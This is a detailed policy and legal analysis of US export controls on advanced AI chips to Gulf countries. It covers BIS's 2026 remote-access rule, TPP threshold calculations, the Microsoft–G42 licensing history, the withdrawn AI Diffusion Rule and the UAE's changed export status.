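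Morrison Foerster reports that BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among connected sites. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

**Later changes of use.** The exporter's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company two years later, the data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must get a license. The law can treat this as an in-country transfer because the end use has changed, even if the chips have not moved.

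Under the *de minimis* exemption, US export rules normally ignore a small share of controlled US content in a foreign-made product, often up to 25% of its value. Morrison Foerster reports that companies can't rely on this exemption when they know of an end use that Section 744.24 restricts. In that case, the control still applies to US chips in a system that a European manufacturer builds for Riyadh, even if the chips make up only a tenth of its value. BIS made a similar claim about some of its other end-use controls in 2023, but ArentFox Schiff found it in the rule's long preamble.

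Section 744.24 does not require a license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS wrote that these "do not pose the same national security threat". The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so an operator who relies on this exception needs to know what its customer is running.

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to covered companies before the rule was published must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions".

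BIS's authority over existing services may be open to challenge. Many operators signed their contracts while BIS's published position was that remote access was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator might still comply because it will need more US chips, even if it believes it would win in court.

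### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Under the EAR, as posted on the regulations site CustomsMobile, the TPP for a license application is the sum of the TPP of each chip. If a data center uses one type of chip, the threshold number of chips is therefore 12 million divided by that chip's TPP.

The standard data center version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. BIS does not count this gain.) This gives

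1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

A separate figure from BIS supports the result. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. At 15,800 TPP per chip, a customer would reach the threshold with about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

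It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 chips, or 42 servers, are enough. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each faster generation of chips will bring smaller rental contracts under the control.

TPP measures speed, so on its face the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s for a year and stay below it, while another that rented 800 for a week would exceed it. The first would get more than 45 times as much computing.

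### A data center in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi lawfully owns 2,000 H100s. The headquarters test does not cover the company, because its owners are Emirati. In January 2027 it rents 500 of the chips to an AI developer based in Beijing. This gives the developer access to about 7.9 million TPP, which is too little for the company to need a license under Section 744.24. The company still has to check for other problems, such as a military end use or a customer on the Entity List.

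In March the developer asks for another 300 chips. This would bring the total to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator must get a license before it agrees. Only the use of the chips has changed, while their owner, country and location are the same as before.

| What the operator provides to the Chinese company | TPP | License needed under Section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi | 7.9 million | No |
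| 800 H100s in Abu Dhabi | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 in Abu Dhabi and 400 in Riyadh, linked | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 in Abu Dhabi and 400 in Riyadh, run separately | 6.3 million at each site | Probably not |
| 800 H100s, used only to recommend products in an online shop | 12.7 million | No |
| 800 H100s, under a service that began before November 19, 2026 | 12.7 million | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |

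The developer could not easily avoid the control by renting through a cloud company in Dubai, because Section 744.24 covers indirect as well as direct access. The Emirati operator would have to ask the cloud company about its customers. Opening an office in Abu Dhabi would not help either, because the control depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

If the data center were in Riyadh, the exporter would have needed a license to deliver the chips, because Saudi Arabia is in group D:4. BIS could have asked about customers before any chips arrived. In both cities, Section 744.24 adds a check when the operator later takes on a large Chinese customer.

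This case is hypothetical. The best-known examples of Chinese companies renting restricted chips come from Southeast Asia, and by early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks. It is not yet known whether Gulf operators will apply for licenses, limit their Chinese customers to 757 H100s or turn them away.

### Pressure on sellers and governments

A rule can also affect sales that it doesn't require a license for. Crowell & Moring advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer, wherever the customer operates. After November 2026, exporters also have reason to ask who the customer's own customers are. A Gulf buyer with no Chinese connections has to answer these questions too, and may wait longer for its chips.

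Chip factories have similar duties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set standards for how they vet new customers. A factory must generally presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip, even if its designer says otherwise. The November 2026 rule left designers in places where AI chips need a license with fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A startup in Riyadh that designs an advanced chip for cars could find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan, even though it has no interest in buying AI chips.

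Sellers may respond by refusing more business than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. Checking the owners and tenants of a buyer in Riyadh costs money, and a mistake could bring a penalty. When chips are so scarce that there is always another buyer, a seller may do better to turn down the order, even if the sale would almost certainly be legal. Vague terms such as "ultimate parent company" strengthen this incentive.

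The argument is plausible, but it shows only that sellers have a motive. The law firms' alerts advise on risk and don't document refused orders. Direct evidence would be hard to find, since a seller has little reason to publicize an order it turned down, and a buyer who receives no offer can't tell whether the reason was export rules, price or scarcity. Over-compliance in the Gulf is therefore likely but not established. A company's internal sales policy, or a set of refused orders that needed no license, would be much stronger evidence.

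In its May 2025 guidance, BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for acting against US national security interests "even where no export violation occurs", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS gave the example of training AI models for companies from China or another D:5 country when the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A listing could cut off a data center operator in Abu Dhabi from new US chips.

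In November 2026 BIS extended such warnings to governments. It said it would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" of the new rule and consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. The rule also allows the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, to add countries to the five it names as diversion risks. The UAE has the most to lose in the Gulf, because it gained its place in A:5 only in July. The warning gives Emirati officials a reason to watch the country's data centers more closely than US law requires.

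## What happened to Gulf buyers between 2023 and early 2026?

From November 2023, most buyers in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar had a presumption of approval for AI chips. Large buyers still waited, some for many months. The earliest well-documented license for a big data center in the UAE went to Microsoft in September 2024. The US government did not announce a large sale to Gulf-owned companies until November 2025, two years after the license requirement took effect.

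The record has wide gaps because of the confidentiality law BIS cited in 2023. Outsiders don't know how many Gulf applications BIS received, how many it refused or how long a typical one took. They know about delays mainly from unnamed sources, and about approvals mainly from companies that chose to announce them. A routine license for 200 chips at a hospital in Doha probably wouldn't make the news, so nearly all the evidence concerns very large orders.

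### Delays in 2024

In May 2024, a Bloomberg article carried by the trade publication AJOT reported that US officials had slowed the licensing of large chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security risks of AI development there. People familiar with the matter said officials had delayed or not answered applications over the previous several weeks, and one said these included applications to sell to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Officials had not concretely defined a large shipment, so exporters could not know whether a smaller order would go through faster.

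According to the same sources, the government wanted time to work out a strategy for advanced chips overseas, including who would manage and secure the data centers. Officials worried partly that Chinese companies could use the chips remotely. Renting chips to them was generally legal at the time, but the license requirement let officials raise the issue before any hardware arrived. The Commerce Department did not deny the slowdown and said it conducted "extensive due diligence" on the most advanced technologies.

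The delays were consistent with the written policy, since a presumption of approval sets no deadline. For a company that has already signed contracts for land and power, waiting a year without a decision may be almost as bad as a refusal.

Al-Monitor (2024) reported the slowdown alongside news that a fund linked to the Saudi state was investing in a Chinese rival to OpenAI. The timing suggests a link, but Bloomberg's sources described a review of the whole region, which gives little reason to think this investment caused the delays.

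Later that year, four researchers who co-wrote *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traveled to the UAE with a group of US policy scholars. Emirati officials told the visitors they accepted the security reasons for the controls but resented how the United States applied them. One objected to the UAE's place in group D:4, where it was "grouped with our crazy neighbors". Officials also wanted clearer guidance on how the UAE could move up the country lists. Cutting ties to China would not have been enough by itself to get the UAE out of D:4, because that list is about missile technology.

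A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was using the slow license approvals "to the extreme" to win back Emirati officials. Microsoft had an interest in saying this because it wanted its licenses, but an Emirati official also described heavy Chinese pressure.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

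Along with the investment, Microsoft and G42 signed what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a binding contract between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments. It covers physical security, cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. CSIS cites press reports that the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

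The agreement did not include an export license. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reports that continued worries about China delayed the approval, which came in September, about five months after the investment. The public learned of it only in December, from unnamed sources who could not identify the type of chip. The sources described three main conditions for the facility, which Microsoft operates:

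- Microsoft must keep out personnel from D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List. This covers people in China and employees of organizations based there.
- People under US Treasury sanctions may not enter either.
- Nobody may use the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

None of these conditions appear in the October 2023 rule. An exporter reading it could predict that an American company in Abu Dhabi would probably get a license, but not what conditions the license would carry. The ban on training models also addressed part of the remote access problem for this one building, two years before BIS restricted that service in a general rule in November 2026.

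G42 had begun cutting its Chinese ties before the Microsoft deal. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023, the month the chip requirement took effect. G42 also said it was scrapping Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, that had cost $1.7 to $2 billion. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched workers remove the equipment.

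The headline sum probably overstates what G42 gave up, because another representative admitted that a sizable part of the equipment had already lost much of its value. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS calls this "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

None of the license conditions that Axios's sources described mentions removing Huawei equipment. Axios presents the removal as a step G42 took to calm the US government, and CSIS describes it as a response to US pressure. Washington had other ways to press G42, including public criticism from a House committee over the company's Chinese connections, but the need for a license was probably still a strong motive. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with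 both sides.

A G42 executive told CSIS that compliance had made the company's costs "too high" and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser controls. G42 had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government framework. CSIS found nothing to contradict the company's account of these controls but could not judge how well they would stop a determined foreign government.

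### Approving a data center in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the existing validated end user program to data centers, including those in the Gulf, from October 2 of that year. The program lets exporters supply an approved foreign company without a separate license for each shipment.

According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), a data center can apply for BIS approval if it is outside China and the other D:5 countries. Exporters may send an approved center AI chips and servers without a license, as long as the shipment matches the name, address and cleared items in the center's official entry. A company with one approved building in Abu Dhabi therefore could not use that approval for another building in the city.

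Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the review may require applicants to describe their customers and security measures in detail. The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. An Emirati operator therefore needed its government's help, however good its own security was.

Under the validated end user program, a buyer would answer BIS's questions once and could then plan several years of chip purchases. With ordinary licenses, a company might build a data center and then wait to learn whether BIS would approve each batch of chips. Emirati officials told CSIS that the program was a promising step toward the stability they wanted.

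The program had little apparent effect on the Gulf deals that followed. When Microsoft and the Commerce Department later described chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, they referred to export licenses and approvals for particular purchases. The program seems to have mattered more as a model for the next rule, which BIS published three months later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, its plan for licensing advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS said the plan would "cultivate secure ecosystems" for the spread of AI. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

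The top tier contained the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers there could import chips with few limits. The bottom tier contained China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and BIS would deny license applications for exports to them by default. All other countries were in the middle tier. Exports to them required a license, with several conditional exceptions and a default allocation for each country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

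Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies were in the middle tier, and so was Israel. This tightened the rules for Israel, which the October 2023 license requirement had exempted as a member of A:6. The Gulf states already needed licenses and would now also face a quota, but small buyers would gain an exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits in TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, they work out as follows.

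| Route for a buyer in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country in total | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, if the country signs an agreement with the United States | 1.58 billion per country in total | 100,000 |
| A company that BIS approves as a "national" validated end user | Rising to about 5.06 billion per company in a country | 320,000 |
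| A US or allied company that BIS approves as a "universal" validated end user | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, also reports that an agreement between governments could double the country cap.

Suppose a university in Riyadh wanted 1,500 H100s. Under the October 2023 rule, its supplier would have needed a license. The university would have been better off under the AI Diffusion Rule, because the order would have fit within the exemption for small orders and would not have counted toward the Saudi quota.

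A Saudi company that wanted 60,000 H100s would have had a harder time, because its order would have exceeded the default quota for the whole country. The company could have waited for its government to sign an agreement, met BIS's security standards to become a national validated end user, or rented chips owned by an American cloud company.

The quota was set in total computing power, so it would have covered fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. The same 790 million TPP that covered 50,000 H100s would have covered only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, but a country that wanted to keep up with the leading AI companies would have fallen behind.

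### The withdrawal

BIS had given companies 120 days to prepare, until May 15, 2025. Days before the deadline, in the same week as President Trump's tour of the Gulf, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule. No Gulf buyer ever had to comply with the quotas. In practice, large orders again needed a license under the October 2023 country lists. The formal rescission took another eighteen months and left parts of the rule in place.

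BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. Some of these countries were close US partners. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes criticism from allies in that tier and notes that the withdrawal left the rule's legal authority intact, so a later administration could bring back a similar rule.

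The other main objection was commercial. Ten days before BIS published the rule, Brad Smith of Microsoft wrote that the United States and China were racing to spread their technology to other countries, and that whichever arrived first would probably win. On this view, a quota on American chips lets Huawei sell to buyers who want more than the quota allows. That might not have happened quickly in the Gulf. According to the CSIS paper, China could not make enough advanced chips to supply large data centers abroad, so an Emirati buyer who had used up the quota might have found few Chinese chips to buy.

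Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule could argue that it improved on the situation in 2024, when Gulf buyers faced an unwritten limit on large shipments and a review with no end date. The rule replaced these with published limits and set out how governments and companies could raise them, which is close to what Emirati officials had asked for. It also gave the United States something to bargain with. According to CSIS, Biden's policy was based on the assumption that other governments would accept security conditions and loosen their ties to China because they wanted the best chips.

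The defenders' case does not depend on the exact quotas. The law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". The prediction was about half right. The new administration dropped the tiers and quotas but kept requiring licenses, attached security conditions to them and negotiated with one government at a time.

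### From the May 2025 agreements to licenses

During Trump's visit, the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. G42 is working with Nvidia and other American companies to develop Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster at the center of the campus. Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

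The agreements did not remove the license requirement, and the first licenses went to American companies. In September 2025 BIS approved new shipments by Microsoft. In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that BIS had recently issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, with projects in the UAE. Bloomberg again cited unnamed sources, and the public did not get a list of the buyers or the number of chips.

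Microsoft announced its own approval in November, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The announcement seemed to conflict with Trump's statement that the most advanced chips would stay in the United States. BIS had approved the licenses in September, so his statement was a poor guide to what the agency had already done.

In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a senior Microsoft executive predicted that other American companies, and possibly G42, would get licenses next. Weeks later, on November 19, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms that the limit applied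 to each company separately.

Both approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these, and it said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The announcement therefore permitted purchases up to a limit, on terms that the parties may still have been discussing. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the announcement as a regulatory precedent for AI deals with other governments and calls the broader approach "Compute Diplomacy".

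On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The government had authorized about 6% of that number. Many headlines about Gulf AI projects use announced figures like Humain's, so it helps to distinguish them from the number of chips BIS has licensed and the number that have arrived.

| Buyer | Announced or planned | Licensed | Reported as delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
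| Microsoft in the UAE, licenses under Biden | Three data centers with room for 80,000 to 90,000 H100s | Total not published | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| Microsoft in the UAE, licenses of September 2025 | Part of a $15.2 billion investment from 2023 to 2029 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | No figure given |
| Oracle and other US companies in the UAE | Various projects | Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars | No figure given |
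| G42 (UAE) | 1-gigawatt cluster, in a campus of 5 gigawatts | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | No figure given |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | No figure given |

Only Microsoft's 21,500 counts chips already in the country. Details of the plans for its three data centers come from CSIS conversations with Microsoft and G42 executives.

Qatar is missing from the table. One of Bloomberg's sources mentioned Qatar as one of the countries whose applications were delayed in 2024, but none of the licenses that companies or officials described in late 2025 was for a Qatari buyer. BIS may have approved smaller sales there that no one announced.

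### Comparing the numbers

The table's units are easy to misread. Microsoft's 60,400 looks much bigger than G42's 35,000, but Microsoft counted in A100s, a chip from 2020, although the new shipments consist of far more powerful GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. If Microsoft converted its figures by TPP, then

60,400 A100s ≈ 300 million TPP ≈ 19,000 H100s

For G42, a cautious estimate treats a GB300 as no faster than the older B200, at 36,000 TPP:

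35,000 GB300s ≈ 1.26 billion TPP ≈ 80,000 H100s

G42's authorization was therefore at least four times as large as Microsoft's. It could be even larger, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two AI chips, and the Commerce Department did not say whether it was counting chips or modules.

By the same arithmetic, G42's authorization alone exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's default quota for the whole UAE by about 60%. This does not prove that withdrawing the rule let G42 buy more. The UAE might have signed an agreement to double its quota, and G42 might have qualified as a national validated end user, with a limit that would have risen to 320,000 H100s. The result would have depended on how BIS judged G42's security, as did the license it received.

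The licensed quantities are small compared with the Gulf's plans. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced that they would deploy about 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip with cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, which is a ninth of Stargate UAE's power capacity and around 2% of the full campus's.

Humain's 27,000 chips would fit within its authorization, although the companies have not publicly linked the two. Hancock reports that the first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026 and the large deployments in mid-2027. On that schedule, Humain would begin installing the chips about a year after the US approval. Agreeing on the security terms may have taken part of that time, but data centers also take a long time to build, and Nvidia's chips were scarce everywhere.

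### What the controls changed

The controls delayed large purchases. Microsoft waited months in 2024 for a license to supply a building, even though it would run the building itself and its partner was already removing Huawei's equipment. G42 and Humain got their authorizations six months after the May 2025 agreements. Some of this delay would have occurred without a license requirement, since buyers everywhere were waiting for chips, but Bloomberg and Axios both describe finished applications that had to wait for officials.

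The effect on quantity is harder to establish. By November 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s in the UAE. G42 had planned to open two of Microsoft's three new data centers by the end of that year, with room for about 30,000. A shortage of licenses, slow construction or a decision to wait for GB300s could explain the gap. The licenses of September 2025 would bring Microsoft's total to around 26,000, close to the capacity of those two buildings. Outsiders cannot know how many chips the Gulf would have bought without the controls, because the license applications that BIS delayed or refused are secret.

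American companies had priority under both administrations. Officials in 2024 wanted to negotiate who would manage the data centers, and the first big licenses went to Microsoft and then to Oracle and others, so a Gulf government that wanted chips soon had good reason to host an American operator. But American companies had their own reasons to come. According to CSIS, Emirati power was plentiful and G42's data center company, Khazna, could build quickly and cheaply. G42 executives said they had wanted a partnership with Microsoft, not its money.

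The preference for American operators was also temporary, at least in the UAE. The authorizations of November 2025 let Gulf-owned companies buy chips on their own account, and in July 2026 BIS exempted G42 and its subsidiary Core42 from chip license requirements (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Gulf-owned data centers can still serve American customers. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, so a US company would use about 60% of the new capacity in a Saudi-owned project.

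Ties with Chinese suppliers changed most visibly at G42, which removed Huawei's equipment, according to several sources. But the change was narrow. In February 2024, while G42 was breaking with Huawei, the state-owned Emirati telecom company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including data centers. According to CSIS, e& also owned 40% of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's data centers. A senior Emirati strategist said that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

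Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology because they believed American technology was better. The controls worked on G42 because it badly wanted chips that only American companies could supply in quantity. If Huawei could offer comparable chips in similar quantities, the same delays might push a Gulf buyer to choose Huawei instead.

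## Which Middle Eastern countries need a license now?

As of December 2026, an exporter needs a US license to send an H100 to any buyer in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Jordan or Egypt. Exporters also need a license for Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Iran, but BIS will probably refuse the application. Most buyers in Israel and Turkey can receive the chip without a license. In the UAE, the government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies are exempt, and everyone else probably still needs a license.

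The "probably" is there because BIS upgraded the UAE in a July rule, then issued a second rule in November that repealed text that part of the July rule relied on.

### The UAE's new status

BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, effective July 10. Under the October 2023 formula, either leaving D:4 or joining A:5 would have ended the country's chip license requirement, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted selected buyers.

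Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that, for most goods, the rule leaves license requirements in place but makes more license exceptions available. Before July, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defense show. The paper corrects some press reports that described the rule as making advanced computing hardware license-free for the whole country.

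Membership of A:5 normally makes a whole country eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), the license exception for sensitive goods. But BIS added a footnote to the UAE's entry that limits eligibility there to approved recipients. The UAE is also unusual among A:5 members because it belongs to none of groups A:1 to A:4, which are based on international export control arrangements. Germany, for example, belongs to all four.

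### Who can receive chips without a license

BIS lists the approved recipients in a new Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that these recipients need neither a license nor a license exception for AI chips.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA | Limits |
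|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No license | No | Expires April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | License, with favorable review | No | Not an approved recipient |
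| Other companies | License (probably, for the strongest chips) | No | May apply for approval |

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee and every end user are approved. The purchaser can be someone else, so a server maker in Taiwan can buy H100s from Nvidia and deliver them to Core42. The list sets no maximum quantity, whereas G42's November 2025 authorization was limited to 35,000 GB300s.

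The difference in the third column affects construction. BIS gives thermal imaging cameras as an example of security equipment that the American companies can now import for their data centers under STA. G42 cannot use STA for the same cameras.

G42's approval is also less secure. In the preamble, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 (270 days after the rule took effect), they will have to apply to keep their status. BIS did not define what becoming a US company involves. The note in the regulation does not include this condition. Under the note, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice, so G42 could meet the preamble's condition and still lose its approval if BIS published nothing.

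Approval of an American company extends to its subsidiaries, but the only G42 subsidiaries on the list are G42 Cloud Technology and Core42. Khazna, G42's data center company, is not listed, so G42's approval would not cover a shipment of servers with Khazna as the ultimate consignee.

Other companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days. BIS says it will consider whether each company can comply with the rules and whether it has done so in the past. The deadline may matter as much as the exemption to Emirati companies that waited months for licenses in 2024.

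For MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that specializes in AI, BIS went less far, saying only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. As Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out, BIS did not make MGX an approved entity. Its suppliers still have to apply for licenses, and they can rely only on a statement of intent in a preamble. But "involving" is broad and could cover a data center that MGX finances and another company runs.

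BIS expects the July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. One application can cover thousands of chips, so even a reduction that seems small for such a large trading partner could involve many chips. But BIS attributes the reduction to license exceptions, which approved chip buyers don't use, so the estimate may not include any chip licenses.

### What the November 2026 rule restored and added

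The October 2023 rule had put all data center chips under one set of country lists. The AI Diffusion Rule split them between two paragraphs of the EAR, and the split was still there in June 2026, in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*:

- Paragraph (A) covered the strongest class, 3A090.a, which includes the H100. It required a license for "any destination worldwide".
- Paragraph (B) covered the weaker class, 3A090.b. It kept the 2023 formula: D:1, D:4 and D:5, minus members of A:5 and A:6.

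BIS had announced that it would enforce paragraph (A) only for the countries in the 2023 formula and for companies covered by the headquarters test. So for about eighteen months, anyone who shipped an H100 to Berlin without a license was relying on an announcement that contradicted the text of the regulation.

BIS formally rescinded the worldwide license requirement in a rule effective November 19. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restored the earlier requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For Saudi Arabia and Qatar, this changed the legal text more than the practice, because BIS had never stopped enforcing the earlier requirement there.

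The rescission also removed several license exceptions and the control on exporting AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. BIS kept one of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, for companies that manufacture advanced computing products. The November rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it.

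BIS then added five countries by name: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It described the risk of diversion there as "unacceptable". None of them is in the Middle East, but Singapore's inclusion shows that membership in Country Group A:6, which Israel also belongs to, no longer guarantees an exemption as it did under the 2023 formula. The Secretary of Commerce can also designate more countries, so Israel or Turkey could come under the requirement without any change to their Country Groups. Designation would add little for a country like Kuwait, which the requirement already covers.

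In the five named countries, exporters do not need a license for chips going to companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exclusion does not extend to the D groups. As a result, the same American buyer can face three different rules:

| Buyer | Malaysia | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No license, with reporting | No license | License |
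| A US cloud company that is not on the UAE list | No license, with reporting | Probably a license, unless BIS approves the company | License |

BIS has declared Malaysia a diversion risk, yet an American company can get chips there more easily than in Saudi Arabia. Concern about diversion alone doesn't easily explain why an American data center needs more supervision in Riyadh than in Johor. The difference may simply result from the drafting. BIS wrote the exclusion for the countries it was adding and restored the older requirement largely unchanged.

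### An Emirati company that is not approved

If a private hospital group in Sharjah that has no approval orders AI chips to analyze medical scans, it is clear whether its supplier needs a license for the weaker class of chip, but less certain for the H100.

The supplier needs a license for chips in 3A090.b unless a license exception applies. Once the UAE left D:4, the formula in paragraph (B) no longer covered it, so in July BIS added the country to the paragraph by name. The July rule was meant to improve the UAE's standing, and it made the UAE the first Middle Eastern country named in the destination clause.

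BIS made the same addition to the Commerce Control List, but less carefully. There, the exclusion of members of A:5 and A:6 comes at the end of the sentence, after both the UAE and the D groups. Since the UAE is now in A:5, a literal reader could argue that the exclusion cancels the mention of the UAE. That argument would probably fail, because paragraph (B) puts the exclusion in parentheses directly after the D groups, and because applying it to the UAE would leave BIS's addition with no effect.

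BIS handled the H100 differently. In July, paragraph (A) still required a license worldwide, so BIS did not need to add the UAE. It wrote in the preamble that it would continue to enforce the requirement in the UAE, except for approved recipients. Baker McKenzie noted this difference between the two classes. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* and Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* advised clients that unlisted recipients still needed a license for either class.

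In November BIS repealed the worldwide requirement, along with the text the July statement depended on. An agency can use a preamble to explain how it will enforce a requirement, but not to create one. Whether the hospital's supplier needs a license for H100s therefore depends on whether the new paragraph (A) names the UAE, as paragraph (B) does. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the UAE. Morrison Foerster's overview of the destinations lists the D groups and the five added countries, which do not include the UAE.

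BIS probably meant to keep the requirement. In its summary, it describes the license for the five countries as "in addition to the current license requirements", and the UAE requirement was current at the time. Dropping it would also have strange results. The hospital could import H100s freely but might need a license for a weaker chip, and G42's approval for the strongest chips would be unnecessary. BIS is unlikely to have made such a large concession unannounced in a rule that mostly tightened the controls.

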